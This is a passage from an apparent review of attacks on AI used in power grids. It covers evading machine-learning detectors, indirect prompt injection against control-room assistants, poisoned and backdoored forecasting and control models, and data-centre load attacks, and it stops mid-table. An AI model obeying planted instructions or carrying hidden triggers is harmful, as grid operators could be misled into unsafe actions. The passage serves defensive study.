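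When the changes were small enough to escape notice, the factory kept about 90% of its savings. Those savings were 3% to 8% of its electricity bill, so the loss was under 1% of the bill. Kortmann and Cramer measured one factory's costs and didn't simulate what would happen to the grid if many factories shifted their electricity use to the wrong hours at the same time.

Attackers can also try to make a grid more expensive to run. *Mind the Intention* (2026) cites earlier work on attacks designed to raise dispatch costs, along with attacks on solar forecasts that undermined secure operation. Reviewing other studies, Kortmann and Cramer report that wind forecasts are most vulnerable when the wind is strong, and that false inertia forecasts can raise a grid's operating costs. The inertia finding may become relevant to a real control room, because ERCOT has listed correcting its inertia forecast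 as a possible use of machine learning.

Training a model on altered inputs makes it more robust, but studies of wind and solar forecasts found that it also made the model less accurate. Simple checks on the inputs don't reduce accuracy. Kortmann and Cramer had to remove solar power that their attack had added at night because it was too obvious. A utility can also compare temperatures from two weather services, which works like the protected meter in the toy grid.

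### Fooling the attack detector

Utilities can add machine-learning detectors to the bad-data test, but an attacker can try to fool them too. Islam and Shihavuddin tested eight types of detector on their simulated grids, using a score that is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.33 for one that gives every sample the same label. When they altered the detectors' inputs without regard to the laws of power flow, the scores of all the accurate detectors fell from at least 0.98 to between 0.28 and 0.33.

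The grids' ordinary bad-data test, which is decades old, flagged every sample created without regard to physical laws, including samples with only random noise added. An attack like this evades the new detector but not the older test, so a study that leaves out the older test will make the attack look stronger than it is.

Islam and Shihavuddin then required the altered measurements to obey the power-flow equations. The bad-data test now flagged them no more often than untouched data. An attacker with full knowledge of a neural-network detector could still lower its score to 0.30. Random changes of the same size that also obeyed the equations did less damage.

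The requirement mainly hindered attackers who didn't know the detector and had to develop their attacks on a substitute. Attacks developed on a neural network kept only a fifth to a third of their effect on detectors built from decision trees, and at a larger size they stopped transferring. But on the 118-bus grid, an attack developed on a tree-based substitute still fooled other tree-based detectors. Keeping the detector's design secret may therefore help, but a utility shouldn't rely on it.

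An attacker can also make a detector raise false alarms. Islam and Shihavuddin used a public set of measurements from a laboratory testbed and set the detectors to flag about 1% of normal samples. One attack that ignored the physics made three of the detectors flag 92% to 94% of samples. Operators would probably start ignoring such a detector, which might help an attacker as much as a detector that raised no alarms.

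The testbed data have the same weakness as the Trust-Hub circuits. Almost half of the test samples had a near-copy in the training data. When Islam and Shihavuddin held out whole files for testing instead, the best detector's score fell from 0.905 to 0.594. Many published detectors may be much weaker than their reported scores suggest, even when no one is attacking the detectors themselves.

### Instructions hidden in text

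A language-model assistant in a control room might summarise alarm logs, look up procedures in a manual or read messages from field crews. It receives its operator's instructions and this material as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them, so it may follow a command that appears in a log entry or a supplier's manual. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. For example, a line in a work order could cause the assistant to leave a certain alarm out of its summary.

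The attacker needs only a way to add text to what the assistant reads, not access to the model or knowledge of H. A contractor who files maintenance reports already has one. The residual test has no equivalent here, because no physical law determines what a manual should contain. Software can still check some of the assistant's output. For example, if the assistant recommends opening a line, an ordinary power-flow calculation can show whether the other lines would overload. A missing alarm is harder to catch because the operator has nothing to check.

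This weakness has appeared in commercial products. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed that it had fixed a flaw known as EchoLeak in its 365 Copilot assistant. The security company Aim Security had shown that one email could make the assistant leak confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

There is little evidence on grid tasks. ERCOT has warned that language models lack safety guardrails, but that is an operator's judgement, not a test result, and there is no publicly known case of hidden text changing what a grid operator did. A useful test would give an assistant the same logs with and without a planted instruction, then record whether its advice changed and whether trained operators followed it. The second measurement matters more because bad advice matters only if someone acts on it, just as a wrong forecast matters only if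 it changes the schedule. If the assistant only drafts summaries, the operator has a chance to notice the mistake, but if it can send commands, the operator may not.

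## Poisoned training data and backdoored forecasting models

Data poisoning alters a grid model itself, so the damage lasts until someone trains a clean replacement, whereas an attacker who feeds the model false inputs has to do it each time the model runs. In simulations, poisoned forecasting models have made local grids more expensive to run and pushed some voltages out of range. Nobody has publicly documented such an attack on a working grid.

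### General damage and hidden triggers

Some poisoning lowers a model's overall performance, but a backdoor leaves ordinary performance almost unchanged until a trigger appears. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the two on pictures of handwritten digits. When they gave 20% of the training pictures random wrong labels, a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 83%. When they stamped a small white square on 20% of the pictures and labelled them all "0", accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 90%, but the classifier read 99% of pictures with the square as "0". A buyer who tests accuracy on ordinary pictures might notice the effect of the random labels but wouldn't detect the backdoor.

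General poisoning can still do a lot of harm to a grid. In *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025) studied three neural network designs that imitate a dispatch program to give answers much faster. They altered the demand figures in the training data for a simulated 200-bus test system. Two of the designs then gave answers more than 200% away from the best solution and broke the grid's physical limits. The third design, which builds those limits into its calculation, never broke one, but its error grew from 4% to 11%.

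That is a good argument for hard limits, though the attack was crude, changing demand figures by up to 75%. Agah and colleagues argue that operators would struggle to notice because most of the values were small, but anyone who compared the training file with the original records would see the change at once.

A backdoor requires more careful poisoning, because the model has to learn a link between the trigger and the false answer. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, proved what the poisoned records must contain if the model learns by minimising squared error:

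forecast with trigger − natural forecast = average change planted in the training data

A forecasting model trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average of the values that follow a pattern. Suppose an input pattern normally precedes 1 MWh of spare solar energy, and the attacker changes the values that follow it to 3, 4 and 5 MWh in different training records. The model learns to forecast 4 MWh after that pattern. The attacker can vary the false values, but if the changes average to zero in the same circumstances, the model learns no backdoor.

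### From a false forecast to an empty battery

Suppose a town's network has solar panels, a 4 MWh battery and a transformer that can safely carry 4 MW from the main grid. Between 6 and 8 pm customers will use 5 MW, partly to charge cars. Electricity costs €50 per MWh at night, €100 at midday and €200 in the evening. The scheduling software fills the battery by 6 pm, using spare solar energy first and buying the rest the night before. Each megawatt imported lowers the voltage at the far end of the line by 1.2%, and the maximum allowed drop is 5%.

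Tomorrow's spare solar energy will be 1 MWh, but the trigger makes the model forecast 4 MWh, so the software buys nothing at night.

| | Correct forecast | False forecast, corrected at midday | False forecast, car charging limited | False forecast, car charging not limited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy bought for the battery | 3 MWh at night | 3 MWh at midday | None | None |
| Battery charge at 6 pm | 4 MWh | 4 MWh | 1 MWh | 1 MWh |
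| Evening imports | 3 MW | 3 MW | 4 MW | 4.5 MW |
| Voltage drop | 3.6% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Car charging postponed | None | None | 1 MWh | None |
| Cost of imported energy | €1,350 | €1,500 | €1,600 | €1,800 |

In every column, the scheduling software correctly finds the cheapest schedule for the forecast it receives. A check that the schedule obeys the grid's limits would therefore pass if it used the same false forecast. The harm depends mostly on whether someone notices the error and can respond. If an operator notices at midday that the panels are producing too little, the attack costs €150. If nobody notices and nobody can slow the car chargers, the transformer runs 12.5% over its limit and the voltage drops too far.

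### GridTroj

GridTroj, the attack framework in *Mind the Intention* (June 2026), designs its false forecasts around these later decisions. One part searches for a forecast that would do a lot of damage to a particular task while still looking like plausible solar or wind output. The other trains the model to produce that forecast when the trigger appears and to forecast normally otherwise.

The researchers simulated three operating tasks on four local networks with 13, 33, 69 and 123 buses. In each test, a model forecast the next day in 15-minute steps, software made a schedule from the forecast, and the researchers ran that schedule against what actually happened. They averaged the results of 200 scenarios for each combination of task and network. The gap in the table is how much worse the result was than it would have been with perfect foresight, so 0.110 means 11% worse.

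| Task | What the software manages | Gap, clean model | Gap, attacked model | Voltages out of range, clean | Voltages out of range, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voltage control | Transformer taps (which adjust voltage), capacitors and similar devices | 0.110 | 0.873 | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Dispatch | Batteries, purchased power, links between lines | 0.013 | 0.185 | 0.07% | 0.28% |
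| Combined | All of these, plus vehicle charging | 0.031 | 0.278 | 0.14% | 0.48% |

In dispatch, the gap measures excess operating cost, which the attack raised from about 1% to 18.5%. The 87% gap in voltage control combines energy losses with penalties for bad voltages, so it doesn't mean that the grid wasted 87% more power. Even under attack, fewer than 1% of voltages on average were outside the permitted range.

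In all three tasks, the gap was smallest on the largest network. For voltage control, it was 1.232 on the 33-bus network and 0.454 on the 123-bus network. Four networks are too few to establish a trend, but the averages may overstate the effect on a utility with thousands of buses.

GridTroj did more damage than earlier backdoors that aimed only at a fixed false forecast. One of those, *BadTime* (2025), produced a gap of 0.599 for voltage control. The comparison agrees with Kortmann and Cramer's factory study, in which the bigger forecast error did less harm. *Mind the Intention* also reports that backdoors generally outperform adversarial inputs, but that evidence is weaker because the adversarial attack used an older kind of forecasting model that was less accurate to begin with.

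Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data did barely better than guessing against GridTroj. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.504 and 0.505, compared with 0.660 and 0.728 against an older attack called BackTime. Some of the false data from older attacks showed solar power at night, which a simple physical check would catch. GridTroj's data contained almost no physically impossible values of this kind.

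The case study followed one attack through the combined task on the 33-bus network. The false forecast overstated solar output, which changed the battery and vehicle-charging schedules but not the transformer-tap and capacitor decisions. The battery didn't charge enough beforehand, the network bought power at peak prices, and the software interrupted car charging in the evening. When the researchers assumed the network could not reduce car charging in real time, their solver found no workable schedule. This shows only that no schedule met all the limits in the model. The researchers call it a severe security failure, but they didn't simulate relays opening or an outage spreading.

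### What the attacker would need

The attacker has to influence both the training data and the live inputs. *Mind the Intention* points out that outside vendors increasingly run small generators and their data feeds, so one compromised vendor might give an attacker access to both. But a compromised vendor that supplies live forecasts could send a false one without using a backdoor. A backdoor is more useful to an attacker who had access to the training data once and can later alter only a few sensor readings, or who wants the false forecast to look like an ordinary model error.

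The paper also describes an attacker who knows nothing about the model's design or training, but its method repeatedly adjusts the forecasting model and the trigger together, which requires control of a model's training. An outsider could do this with a substitute model and supply only the poisoned data, but the utility's own model might then learn the backdoor less well. The reported results are therefore better evidence about a malicious or compromised model supplier than about someone who adds poisoned records to an archive.

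The simulations also fixed the vehicle-charging plan and the on-off decisions a day ahead. Many real operators update forecasts during the day and can change a battery's schedule within minutes, which would prevent much of the harm if they noticed the error in time, as in the toy example. Batteries that an aggregator controls automatically would have less protection.

### A backdoor in a fault detector

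*Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) describes an attack on a model that detects voltages that are too high or too low. The attack used simulated data from a 123-bus network and made the model report "no fault" when a fault was present. Unlike GridTroj, this backdoor doesn't create a new problem, so an attacker who wanted to do damage would need to disturb the voltage some other way or wait for an accident.

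The backdoor lowered the model's accuracy on clean data from 0.87 to 0.84. A buyer who had never seen the version without the backdoor would have no reason to suspect a model that scored 0.84. But even without the backdoor, the model was wrong in 13% of cases, so a utility would be unwise to switch off its ordinary voltage alarms, which would still respond to a fault that the backdoor concealed.

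Jean and Kuniyilh report that the attack worked with 10% of the training data poisoned and worked better as that share rose to 40%. Those are large shares of a utility's records. They also assumed that the attacker takes part in the training and controls some of the devices that later send measurements.

*Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (2022) demonstrated backdoor attacks on models that identify which line has failed. *Mind the Intention* therefore overstates its novelty when it claims to be the first to identify the backdoor threat in power system operation. Its new contribution is to link a false forecast to the schedule.

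### Controllers that learn from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward for good results, and gradually favours the actions that earn more. Researchers want to use it to run batteries and control voltage. A backdoor in such a controller can affect the grid more directly than one in a forecasting model, because the controller's output is already a command.

Most of the evidence from energy systems is about general poisoning. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of the threat to power grids, describes a program that learns to set electricity prices. Poisoning could stop it from learning, make it lose money or raise peak demand, which is the effect that matters to a grid operator.

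Evidence about backdoors comes from other fields. *SleeperNets* (2024) planted them in simulated robots, games, self-driving cars and stock trading by altering less than 0.05% of the training data, far less than the fault-detection study used. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) demonstrated one on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, when the attacker could alter only some of its inputs. An attacker targeting a grid controller would face the same difficulty, since they might be able to tamper with only a few of the grid's meters. Neither study shows that a backdoored battery controller would get past a grid's limits and alarms.

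### Shared training, downloaded weights and updates

Utilities can train a model together without sharing their data. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy on its own records and sends only the changes to the weights to a central server, which averages them. This protects customers' privacy, but the server can't inspect the records behind a change. If nine participants send a change of +1 and a tenth sends −20, the average is −1.1. Using the median instead gives +1, so the bad participant has no effect. The survey *Federated Learning for Smart Grid* (2024) also describes stealthier attacks, as well as backdoors that several compromised participants plant together. The median is a weaker defence against these.

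Other buyers start from weights that someone else has published. *TrojanTO* (2025) describes how an attacker could use a small set of data to add a backdoor to a trained control model, then upload the model to a public site. An employee with access to a company's weights could add a backdoor in the same way. Neither would have to tamper with the original training data.

Buyers often train a downloaded model further on their own data, but this may not remove a backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested language-model agents and found that backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time after training on thousands of clean examples. The researchers had poisoned 25% to 50% of the original data, so those backdoors were probably harder to remove than most. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) hid a backdoor in one of the model's components, where it survived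 complete retraining. They tested it only on Atari video games, but the lesson applies to any utility that retrains with the same third-party software.

File checks solve a narrower problem. Some model files can run hidden code when a computer opens them, and attackers have uploaded such files to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that a safer file format, SafeTensors, prevents this but doesn't change how the model behaves. Hugging Face has introduced signing for models, though few publishers use it. As with inverter firmware, signing doesn't help if the problem began with the publisher, for example in poisoned training data.

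A vendor's update to a forecasting model could contain a backdoor or have been trained on poisoned data, just as the original could, and a utility that tested version 1 knows little about version 2. The utility can run both versions for a while and compare their forecasts.

### Cleaning the data before training

Provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and who has changed it since. If the utility stores a checksum (a short code computed from a file) when a record arrives, it can later tell whether someone has altered the archive. Provenance also lets it exclude all of a vendor's data if it finds that the vendor has been compromised. But provenance can't reveal that a meter was already sending false readings, and it is hard to reconstruct for old data. ERCOT describes its own records as incomplete and scattered, which suggests that reconstructing their provenance would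 be slow.

Obioma and colleagues developed SafeTime, a defence that searches training data for the planted changes instead of the trigger. It compares unusual stretches of each data series with the same time of day on other days, because a normal morning rise also appears on those days while a planted change usually doesn't. In each suspicious series, it then replaces the values the model would learn to predict with estimates from the other series.

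Obioma and colleagues tested SafeTime and other defences on traffic, weather and electricity data with six types of forecasting model. The table gives average results against BackTime. An attack counts as successful when the forecast is closer to the attacker's target than to the true values. Without a trigger, this happened by chance 15% of the time.

| Defence | Attack success | Change in ordinary forecast error |
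| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | – |
| Smoothing the inputs | 78% | +1% |
| Further training on the untrusted data | 78% | +3% |
| Further training on data known to be clean | 55% | −6% |
| Removing some of the model's connections, then training on clean data | 35% | −5% |
| TimeGuard | 31% | +4% |
| SafeTime | 14% | −8% |

On the electricity data, SafeTime reduced attack success from 85% to 2%. It took about 13 minutes on one processor core, which is little time for a utility that retrains every few weeks.

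SafeTime has weaknesses that matter for grids. Obioma and colleagues let an attacker test poisoned data against SafeTime in advance. On the electricity data, SafeTime found 95 of the 96 altered series, but when the attacker restored those 95 and kept only the last one altered, the backdoor still worked. Losing 95 series would ruin some attacks, but it might not matter to someone who wants to corrupt a single series, such as a city's total demand.

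False alarms can also make forecasts worse. SafeTime flagged 8 of the 21 series in a clean weather data set, and replacing them raised the forecast error by 4%. In one test with poisoned weather data, it wrongly flagged nine series and the ordinary error tripled. Obioma and colleagues did not test SafeTime against GridTroj. GridTroj's data has only seven series, so SafeTime would have few others to compare a suspect series with or rebuild it from, and its success on the larger electricity data may not carry over.

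TimeGuard instead starts training on the records in each series that look most reliable and gradually adds more. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also explains why older defences fail. The researchers adapted 13 of them from other kinds of AI. Most judged all the series together, so the clean series masked an attack on a few. Some looked for records that were unusually easy or hard for the model to learn, but within a few rounds of training the poisoned records looked like clean ones.

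Three of the 13 tried to spot a trigger in live inputs. The best scored 0.551 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing, so GridTroj's success against two detectors isn't unusual. Nguyen and colleagues say TimeGuard keeps ordinary accuracy within 5% of an undefended model's. That holds for their main traffic data, but on electricity transformer measurements, TimeGuard's error under the BackTime attack was 14% higher than the undefended model's.

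### Clean reference models and retraining

A utility with some data it trusts can train a reference model on that data and compare it with the model it bought, which would expose careless poisoning. On Obioma and colleagues' electricity data, BackTime made the model's ordinary error 66% higher than that of a model trained on clean data. GridTroj is harder to find this way because it raised the ordinary error by only 4% to 16%, depending on the network, and a buyer could easily attribute that to a difference in model design.

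Running the reference model every day should be more useful, because the two forecasts would diverge when the trigger appears. In the toy example, one model would forecast 1 MWh of spare solar energy and the other 4 MWh. The gap may be smaller in practice, because Obioma and colleagues found that some triggers also pushed clean models toward the attacker's target, as an adversarial input would. The comparison also fails if both models learned from the same poisoned archive.

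Retraining from scratch on clean data is the surest way to remove a backdoor that came from poisoned records, provided that any third-party software is also clean. Retraining on the old archive would reintroduce the backdoor. Clean data are hard to identify because an attacker may have altered the records long before anyone became suspicious.

### Scanning a finished model

A utility that buys a finished model may never see its training data. The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years on this problem in its TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to scan for a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the scanner has been trained on models known to be clean or poisoned. Trigger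 inversion works backwards to find an input change that would set off the backdoor. It needs much more computing, but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's tests.

Weight analysis might suit small grid models, but TrojAI covered image, text, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity models, not models that forecast demand or solar output. Scanners that worked on one kind of AI often failed on another, and many were sensitive to ordinary choices such as how long to train the model. Someone would therefore have to build a large set of clean and backdoored forecasting models before a utility could trust a scan. Even then, a scan that found nothing would not rule out a backdoor split between the model and its chip.

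False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models also develop weaknesses. A picture classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, and a scanner can mistake that shortcut for a planted trigger. A forecasting model could learn a similar shortcut if one weather station happened to malfunction only on cold days. The utility would still want to fix that weakness, since an attacker could exploit it, but the scan wouldn't prove that the vendor had acted maliciously.

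Reese and colleagues found no reliable way to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance. Repairs reduced the risk, but defenders could not be sure the backdoor was entirely gone. A utility that gets a credible warning of a backdoor in a small forecasting model would do better to replace the model than to repair it.

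## Using AI data centres' demand to disturb the grid

Load-altering attacks disturb the grid by changing how much power its customers use, instead of by tampering with the grid's own equipment and software. Researchers first studied attacks through household appliances, which an attacker would have to take over in huge numbers. A single AI data centre can now draw as much power as several hundred thousand air conditioners. Accidents have also shown what happens when many data centres disconnect from a grid at once.

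### Household appliances

In *BlackIoT* (2018), Soltan, Mittal and Poor of Princeton University described an attack they called MadIoT, short for "manipulation of demand via IoT" (the internet of things). The attacker controls many internet-connected air conditioners or water heaters in one region and switches them on or off at the same time, without access to the grid's own computers.

All the results came from simulations. In a nine-bus test system, a sudden 30% rise in demand made every generator disconnect. An attacker would need about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters to cause that rise. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a rise of only 1% overloaded lines and started a cascading failure that cut off 86% of demand. That rise would take about 210,000 air conditioners drawing 1 kW each, or 210 MW in total.

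Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019), which simulated a North American grid with more than 5,000 buses. They paid closer attention to how protection equipment reacts and also tried stronger attacks. Some attacks split the grid into separate parts or forced it to disconnect blocks of customers, but the grid withstood a wide variety of attacks without a system-wide blackout.

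The reply is better evidence about a large, well-protected grid, though it covers only one. The Polish result suggests that the modelled grid was already close to failure, since demand on a working grid often rises by more than 1% in an hour, though more gradually than in the simulated attack. Even a "controlled" outage, which is meant to protect the rest of the grid, leaves some customers without power. Neither study tested an attack on real equipment.

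### Why AI training makes demand rise and fall

Thousands of GPUs may work on one training job. Each GPU processes some examples and calculates how the model's weights should change. The GPUs then exchange their results before starting the next round. They use a lot of power while calculating and less while waiting for data, and because they do this in sync, the whole job's power demand rises and falls with each round.

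*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models AI training in rounds that last about a second. Calculation takes 55–80% of each round, and power use falls by an average of 30% during the rest. Answering users' questions produces no such rhythm, because the questions arrive at random times and their effects on power use mostly average out.

The power swings also depend on how well engineers have tuned the training job. In *Rented Oscillations*, Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured one GPU in a laboratory and found that an efficient training job drew nearly constant power, while an inefficient one switched between high and low power.

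Swings in power demand from jobs in the same building can cancel each other out. Suppose two jobs each draw 100 MW for half of every second and 50 MW for the other half. Their total demand alternates between 200 and 100 MW if they rise and fall together, but stays at 150 MW if one rises exactly when the other falls.

Alexakis and colleagues used their measurements to model a whole facility. When one job used all the AI computing, demand swung by 58% of its average. With many small jobs at different rhythms, the swing was only 12%. But when three large, uncoordinated jobs accounted for 40% of the demand, the swing was 29%, so a shared data centre's demand can oscillate without an attacker.

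### How a periodic load excites a grid

A rhythm of this kind barely changes the average frequency of a large grid. In the 50 Hz grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, 100 MW of extra demand lowers the frequency by about 0.006 Hz in half a second, and the frequency recovers when demand falls again. The rhythm is dangerous if it matches one of the grid's natural oscillations.

Generators in different regions behave a little like weights joined by springs, which are the power lines. If a disturbance pushes one group of generators ahead of the others, the flow of power pulls it back, it overshoots, and the groups swing against each other. Damping, partly from automatic controls on the generators, makes the swings die away. A load whose demand rises and falls in time with the swings can keep them going.

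For a single natural oscillation, engineers can estimate how much bigger the response is than it would be to a constant push of the same size:

amplification = 1 ÷ √[(1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²]

Here r is the load's frequency divided by the grid's natural frequency, and ζ is the damping ratio, which is zero if the swings never die away. When the frequencies match (r = 1), the amplification is 10 for ζ = 0.05 and 100 for ζ = 0.005, so weak damping makes a small load much more dangerous. If the load oscillates twice as fast as the grid's natural swing (r = 2), the amplification is only about 1/3.

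Real grids have many natural oscillations. In simulations of western and north-eastern North American test systems, Ko and Zhu found that larger single sites or more similar rhythms could strengthen the swings. Spreading data centres across a region could also make the swings worse. Planners therefore can't assume that several smaller sites are always safer than one large one.

A data centre can disturb a grid in two other ways, which need different remedies.

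| Disturbance | Speed | What it mainly affects | Best evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden load loss | One large change within seconds | Frequency and voltage across a region | Real accidents of up to about 3,800 MW |
| Slow oscillation | Around one swing a second | Generators and the flow of power between regions | Real oscillations linked to data centres; attacks only in small tests and simulations |
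| High-frequency distortion | Hundreds or thousands of changes a second | Nearby inverters, power supplies and transformers | Laboratory tests and simulations |

### Bit2Watt and high-frequency distortion

In *Bit2Watt*, Ji, Pan and Xu (2026) studied an attacker who rents GPUs as an ordinary data-centre customer and makes their power use change rapidly. In laboratory tests of six GPU models, each could change its power use more than a thousand times a second, with swings of 103 to 355 watts.

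The team also tested a cluster of about 100 GPUs. When the supply voltage changed by more than 10%, the cluster's power use changed by only about 1%. An electric heater draws less current when the voltage drops, which helps steady the network. A GPU cluster draws more current to keep its power constant, which pulls the voltage down further. This can weaken damping in a small network. In measurements, a Texas Instruments inverter kit was especially sensitive to disturbances at certain high frequencies.

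Ji and colleagues then connected six GPUs to an 8 kW laboratory network, with about 40% of the power coming through a real solar inverter. The attack distorted the current drawn from the network by the GPUs' uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which uses batteries and power electronics to keep computers running when the grid fails. The ripple in the UPS's internal voltage rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the recommended limit. The team reported no damage or shutdown.

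The larger effects appeared in a simulated 1 MW local system, in which GPUs made up about a quarter of the demand. When distributed energy resources supplied 90% of the power and the attacker controlled 1,000 GPUs, current distortion reached 46.8%. When those resources supplied 10%, distortion was 19.6%, still above the 13% guideline that the team used. The damping ratio fell from 0.46 with 200 manipulated GPUs to −0.27 with 1,000, and a negative ratio means that oscillations grow.

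The 46.8% is the ratio of the unwanted components of the current to the useful one. Ji and colleagues misread it as meaning that nearly half of the current is wasted. The squares of the components add, so the total current is √(1 + 0.468²) = 1.10 times the useful part. The extra 10% can still overheat equipment, particularly because high-frequency current meets more resistance.

The simulation is a worst case because it assumes that all 1,000 GPUs change their power use in perfect step. Unless the printed formula is a misprint, the simulation also overstates the attack by assuming power swings that are physically impossible. In the formula, the GPUs' demand averages 50 kW and swings 200 kW in each direction, so it is below zero for about 40% of every cycle, which would mean the GPUs were supplying power to the network. The full swing of 400 kW also exceeds the 350 kW that 1,000 of these 350-watt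 GPUs can draw.

Alexakis and colleagues object that a data centre's power electronics absorb most such fast changes before they reach the wider grid. *Bit2Watt*'s own measurements largely support this objection. The servers' power supplies removed much of the high-frequency signal, but the UPS turned some of the disturbance into lower-frequency distortion, at a few hundred cycles a second, that reached the network. The objection is therefore a strong argument against a regional blackout, but it doesn't rule out trouble for equipment near the data centre.

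A small network might be more vulnerable if the attacker could also tamper with its inverters. *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (Yu, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker who sends an AI service unusually demanding requests and changes the control settings of solar inverters. Together, these changes made the inverters' frequency swing by more than 20%, which neither did alone. However, an attacker with that much access to the inverters could probably switch them off without involving the AI service.

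### Rented Oscillations and slow swings

*Rented Oscillations* describes an attacker who rents much of a shared data centre and makes the power demand of many training jobs rise and fall together, while each job looks merely inefficient. The attacker uses slower changes in demand, which are harder for power electronics to absorb. Smoothing a 1 kW change takes 0.1 joules of stored energy if the change lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, but 500 joules if it lasts half a second.

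With the institution's permission, Alexakis and colleagues tested the idea on one of the world's 20 fastest supercomputers, using ordinary processors because its GPUs weren't available yet. At their laboratory about 1 km away, which shared a substation with the supercomputer, the voltage oscillated by 0.2 volts peak to peak. The team attributed the small signal to their control of only a small share of the machine and to the batteries and flywheels that reportedly support it.

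The larger effects again came from simulation. In a 68-bus test system with a 420 MW data centre, the oscillation pushed some generators' automatic controls to their limits. These controls normally damp swings, but at their limits they can't respond any further. At one generator, the swing grew to about nine times what a standard calculation predicted. The team had cut that generator's inertia by 30% to make the effect clearer. With the original inertia, one of the generator's controls still reached its limit when demand swung by only about 5 MW, and another did so at about 70 MW.

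Even so, the simulated swings stayed within bounds and didn't lead to a collapse. Alexakis and colleagues say such oscillations could make generators reduce their output or disconnect, but they didn't simulate a blackout.

They also connected 20 real computers, drawing about 9 kW in total, to a simulation of Saudi Arabia's transmission network. They scaled up the computers' demand to represent a 1 GW data centre and assumed that the attacker controlled all its computing. The frequency at one generator swung roughly 0.1 Hz above and below normal (0.067 Hz root mean square). That is about a fifth of the drop at which most US grids start disconnecting customers.

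### What separates 0.2 volts from a blackout

On a 230-volt supply, 0.2 volts is less than 0.1%. If the effect grew in proportion to the power involved, demand would have to vary by nearly 60 times as much to cause a 5% voltage swing at the same laboratory. Even that would be a local problem, like the voltage wobble any large machine can cause for its neighbours by switching on and off. The test didn't show generators in different regions swinging against each other.

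To cause a blackout by manipulating data centre demand, an attacker would probably need to make tens or hundreds of megawatts rise and fall together, at a frequency the grid damps poorly. The oscillation would have to build up before the data centre's operator stopped the jobs or the utility disconnected the building. It would then have to make relays disconnect generators or lines, and those losses would have to exceed the grid's reserves or spread to other equipment.

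The simulations are reasonable evidence that one large data centre could stress nearby generators, but weak evidence that someone renting computers could black out a country. Limits on how much one customer can rent make the attack harder, though they wouldn't apply to a dishonest operator or an intruder in the facility's management software.

Data centres have already produced some oscillations on real grids. Alexakis and colleagues cite sustained oscillations from a facility on the network of Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia. Ko and Zhu cite monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz. Neither paper attributes these oscillations to an attack.

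### When data centres leave the grid by accident

On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line led to the sudden loss of about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand in Virginia. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's main grids, warns operators in its *Incident Review* that data centres and cryptocurrency mines may disconnect in large numbers even when relays clear a fault correctly.

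*3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes a sequence of six faults. Most of the demand disconnected from the grid on the third voltage dip, when the data centres' own protection systems moved them to backup power. The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz because the region shares the inertia of a very large grid.

The voltage rose too, because less power was flowing through the lines. According to NS Energy, NERC noted that planners had traditionally prepared for large losses of generation but not for simultaneous losses of demand this large.

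The same area lost another 1,500 MW of demand on 17 February 2025. A much larger loss followed on 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service. PJM, the region's grid operator, says 2,970 MW of data-centre demand dropped off the grid first. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to drop off. The two drops total 4,069 MW, but PJM's total demand fell by 3,779 MW, and PJM describes the loss as about 3,800 MW.

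In its slides, PJM (2026) reported a peak frequency of 60.092 Hz and no relay malfunctions. McLaughlin reported for Reuters that the voltage disturbance could be felt from Washington to Chicago. PJM told power stations to reduce their output, brought the imbalance within its limit in nine minutes, and reported no significant effect on reliability.

These events show a weakness in how planners apply the N-1 rule. The grid could cope with losing the line, but the line's failure also cut demand by more than several large power stations could have supplied. A study that assumes the data centres stay connected would miss most of the disturbance.

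An attacker who made the same facilities switch to backup power would cause the same rise in frequency and voltage. The attacker would probably need access to the power controls of many separately owned buildings, unless a shared supplier had remote access to them. No such attack is publicly known, and the accounts of these events contain no sign of one.

The July 2026 accident also casts doubt on *Bit2Watt*'s most dramatic result. Ji and colleagues simulated a European network with 9,241 buses, in which a disturbance to 2% of total demand led to 81% of demand being cut off. In the accident, PJM lost nearly 4% of its demand within minutes and kept the grid running. The two disturbances weren't identical, and a more heavily loaded grid might have done worse. However, the simulation also assumed the initial 2% disturbance, which was far larger than the 1 MW system in which the team had studied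 the GPU attack.

### Comparing the safeguards

No single measure deals with all three disturbances.

| Safeguard | Sudden load loss | Slow oscillation | High-frequency distortion | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
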